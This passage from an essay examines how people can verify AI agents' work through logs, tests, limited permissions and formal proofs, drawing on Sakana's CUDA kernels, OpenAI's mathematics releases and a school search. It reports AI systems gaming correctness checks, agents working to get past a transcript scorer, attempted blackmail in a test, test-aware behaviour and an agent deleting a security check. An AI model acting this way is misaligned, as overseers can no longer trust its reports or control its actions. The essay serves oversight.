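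This is the best case for visibility without evaluation. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example, since investigators used the agents' transcripts to reconstruct what nobody had pieced together at the time. But someone has to notice the harm while the record still exists. Searching the record also can't undo the leak, and it can lead people to judge unfairly in hindsight, because a deletion that looked reasonable in the spring looks reckless once they know what it led to.

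### Responsibility and deterrence

A record can also help settle who should be held responsible for the harm. The owner asked only for a faster page. The agent chose to delete the check, and the vendor's settings may have let it edit security code without asking anyone. Investigators can separate these contributions if the log includes the instructions, the permissions and any approvals.

A log of approvals could easily shift the blame to the person least able to judge the work. If the owner clicked "approve" before the deletion, the vendor can point to her click. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a click proves only that she had a chance to stop the deletion.

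People who expect an investigation may also behave better beforehand. An accountant who invents deductions may not fear his client, who can't spot them, but he may fear a tax inspector two years later. A record can therefore deter him even if nobody who sees it today understands it. Companies that build agents have similar reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and they can change how their agents behave.

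It is much less clear that later scrutiny deters the agent. A deployed model has no job to lose, and its weights don't change when an investigator reads its log. Developers can use the findings to train the next version, but that is closer to selective breeding than to deterrence. A model could also have learned to act differently when its input suggests that someone will check.

There is some evidence that the prospect of being observed can restrain a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in Anthropic's test only after researchers had removed its internal signs that the situation was fake, though recognising a test isn't quite the same as expecting an investigation. But many of the agents in the July attack expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they spent days on ways to get past it, as people who expect an audit sometimes do. A company that relies on its logs to keep an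 agent honest is therefore taking a risk that nobody has yet measured.

### How outsiders caught Sakana's mistake

Publishing a record can expose a fault before it does much harm, if the record reaches someone who can judge it. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips. Sakana's system used language models to translate machine-learning code into kernels, small programs that run on those chips, and then to rewrite the kernels repeatedly to make them faster. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

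Sakana released kernels that outsiders could run and inspect. Anyone with a suitable chip can time a kernel, though few people can write a good one. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, found a subtle error in Sakana's code. Sakana announced its results and walked back its claims in the same week.

The system had found a way to exploit memory in the testing code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A program can do this if, for example, the test has just calculated the right answer and left it in memory for the program to copy. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to the system marking its own homework.

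In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana admitted that the system could also exploit other weaknesses in the tasks. The company apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise its paper. According to a Nikkei Asia story listed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said that the real gains would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level" (a 100% gain means twice as fast).

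Sakana's researchers later published a fuller account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their kernel-writing system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set, but 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. KernelBench tested each kernel on only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could pass by working for that configuration alone. The researchers built a new set of tests that varies the inputs and measures speed in several ways.

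Lange and colleagues also had language models read kernels and predict whether each would fail. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, on sets of only 30 kernels. The researchers used these predictions to choose which kernels to test on a real chip, not to replace the test.

### Someone competent, motivated and heard

Sakana's staff had at least as much of the record as the outsiders. By publishing, the company reached people who were better placed to notice the fault, although it hadn't known who they were.

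This can work even if competent readers are rare. Suppose one reader in 1,000 could recognise a certain flaw, and each of those has a 20% chance of finding it and speaking up. If 100 people look, the chance that somebody reports the flaw is about 2%. If 10,000 people look, it is about 86%. But if the same 10,000 readers are spread evenly over 722 documents, each document gets about 14 readers, and the chance that somebody reports such a flaw in a given document falls to about 0.3%. These figures assume that readers work independently, which they often don't.

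The readers also need a reason to look. People who wanted faster code had reason to time Sakana's kernels, and a claim of a hundredfold speed-up attracts sceptics. Nobody has a comparable reason to read the trace of a repair to one small shop.

Judging an AI's work can require very specific knowledge. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open math problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, objected right away. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. OpenAI's staff deleted most of their posts. Many mathematicians could have checked the solutions, but Bloom was the one who knew what "open" meant on his site.

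Finally, someone has to listen to objections and warnings. Beyer and Bloom publicly objected to public claims, so the companies could hardly ignore them. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives before the July attack had much less effect.

### Leaving less to judge

The shop owner can't count on a stranger like Bloom. She can, however, set up the work so that less of it needs judging.

One way is to write tests before the agent starts. The owner could have required that a customer who tries to open another customer's order is refused. The agent's deletion would then have failed the test, and she could have read the result without knowing any code. Unlike the ticks in Microsoft's experimental display, that result wouldn't have depended on the agent's own claims. A test is better evidence if someone else writes it and the agent can't alter it or reach its answers. Sakana made the mistake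 of leaving such access open.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents in a setting where they could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into their programs. Tests hidden from the agents only slightly improved detection of cheating, while an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. So it makes sense to use an AI reviewer as well as tests, particularly for code.

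When an agent does research or gives advice, it can cite a source for each claim. A user who doubts that a museum opens on Mondays then needs to read only one line on the museum's website and can ignore the agent's 40 other steps. This helps only if somebody opens the link. An analysis described in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Software can catch most invented citations by searching a catalogue, but checking that a real source supports the claim is harder.

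Reversible actions let the observer wait and judge the result. An agent can move files to a bin instead of erasing them, save an email as a draft, or buy tickets that the museum will refund. This helps only if the fault appears while the action can still be reversed. The owner can restore her deleted line at any time, but a stranger will still know what he read before she did.

Narrow permissions limit the damage whether or not anyone understands the trace. If the ticket agent has a payment card that works once and for no more than €50, the user can't lose more than €50. She has to trust the bank to enforce that limit, but she doesn't have to trust the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen's objection that somebody has to predict the failure first applies to a list of forbidden actions. To write a list of permitted actions, someone has to know what the job needs, which is usually easier than predicting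 everything that could go wrong. The shop's agent, for example, could have permission to change the page's images and layout but not its security code.

Restricting an agent's permissions isn't enough on its own either. An agent that is allowed to do very little isn't very useful, and the restrictions have to hold. In July, the restrictions in OpenAI's sandboxes did not hold.

### What a proof checker verifies

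Mathematics offers the most complete example of work built to be checked. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A program then rejects the proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. This keeps small doubts about each step from adding up over 1,000 steps, as they do for a human reader. People still have to check that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't use "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step left unproved.

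According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI published ten results on 249 pages in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. Someone who only wants to know if the results are true can skip the arguments and read just the formal statements and the definitions they use, which is much less reading.

But she must still judge whether each formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose a shop wants a proof that its program never lets the stock of umbrellas fall below zero. Lean's counting numbers start at 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 with them gives 0. If someone writes the statement with counting numbers, it is true of every program, including one that sells five umbrellas when only three are left. Lean will accept the proof even though it doesn't show whether the shop's program oversells.

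Such mistakes are common even among specialists. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited them and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same work reports that contributors to FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had made 511 corrections to mistranslations by October 2026.

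A correct formal statement can also come with a written proof that Lean never checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof claiming that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the expression is 1, but this product is −1.) When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the right factors and returned a valid proof of the theorem. A reader who heard that Lean had verified the proof might well believe the false one.

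Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI published both versions in September 2026. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean version doesn't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

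Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to understand the written argument or use part of it in her own work, though hardly to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

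Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity when it translates mathematical prose into a formal language. This result concerns the general problem, so a specialist can still check a particular statement, especially a short one.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, write that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and had complete Lean proofs for 42%, or about 156. Four days after the release, they knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

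OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or to clarify or correct their claims. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public, so readers can see what changed.

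Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts. If OpenAI is right, the episode is not evidence that publishing the papers helped to find errors, and the company could have finished its audit before publishing them.

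Mathematicians have confirmed much less than one might assume from the number of Lean proofs. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings when they were released, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late November, Infobae was still reporting expectations rather than confirmation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was most concerned about those without a Lean version.

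Some of the papers are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The manuscripts are public, but even a specialist couldn't evaluate the argument in this one.

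*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, an AI checker that works without the proof assistant Lean, and reports that it found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision. It also describes another mathematician's AI-assisted proof, which passed three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. A clean AI review is therefore not a substitute for a formal proof or a specialist.

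OpenAI handled its next results differently. In late October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, including two who had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the proof. OpenAI published the text and a Lean version immediately at their request, so qualified people had already agreed to read the proof when it came out. But the company withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Nobody else can check that proof until the committee releases it.

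### Finding a school

Even where Lean works well, it relies on a precise statement of what counts as success, and most requests to agents don't include one. A parent who asks an agent to find the best school for her child can write some tests in advance, but they cover only part of what she wants.

| Part of the request | A check she could set in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Near enough to home | The bus timetable shows a journey under 30 minutes | Whether a tired seven-year-old can manage it every day |
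| Has a free place | The school confirms this in writing | Very little |
| No school overlooked | Every school on the local authority's list appears, or has a stated reason for its absence | Whether the reasons are good ones |
| Good teaching | A link to an inspection report from the past three years | Whether the same teachers still work there |
| Right for this child | None that covers it | Nearly everything |

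To complete the last row, the parent would have to list everything that might matter to her, and how much. She may learn some of it only on a visit, when she notices the playground is loud and remembers how her son reacts to noise. Other things, such as whether he will make friends, can't be known yet. If he is unhappy two years later, she still won't know whether he would have been happier elsewhere.

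The agent could turn "best" into a score that combines exam results, distance and inspection grades. Software could then verify that the top-ranked school has the highest score. As with the shop's proof about umbrellas, the answer would be correct, but to a different question from the one the parent asked.

She would do better to ask the agent only for a list of every school that passes the tests, with a source for each fact and a reason for each exclusion, and to handle the applications herself. She could check most of that list in an evening. But she would also have to visit the schools and choose between them, which was the hardest part of the original task.
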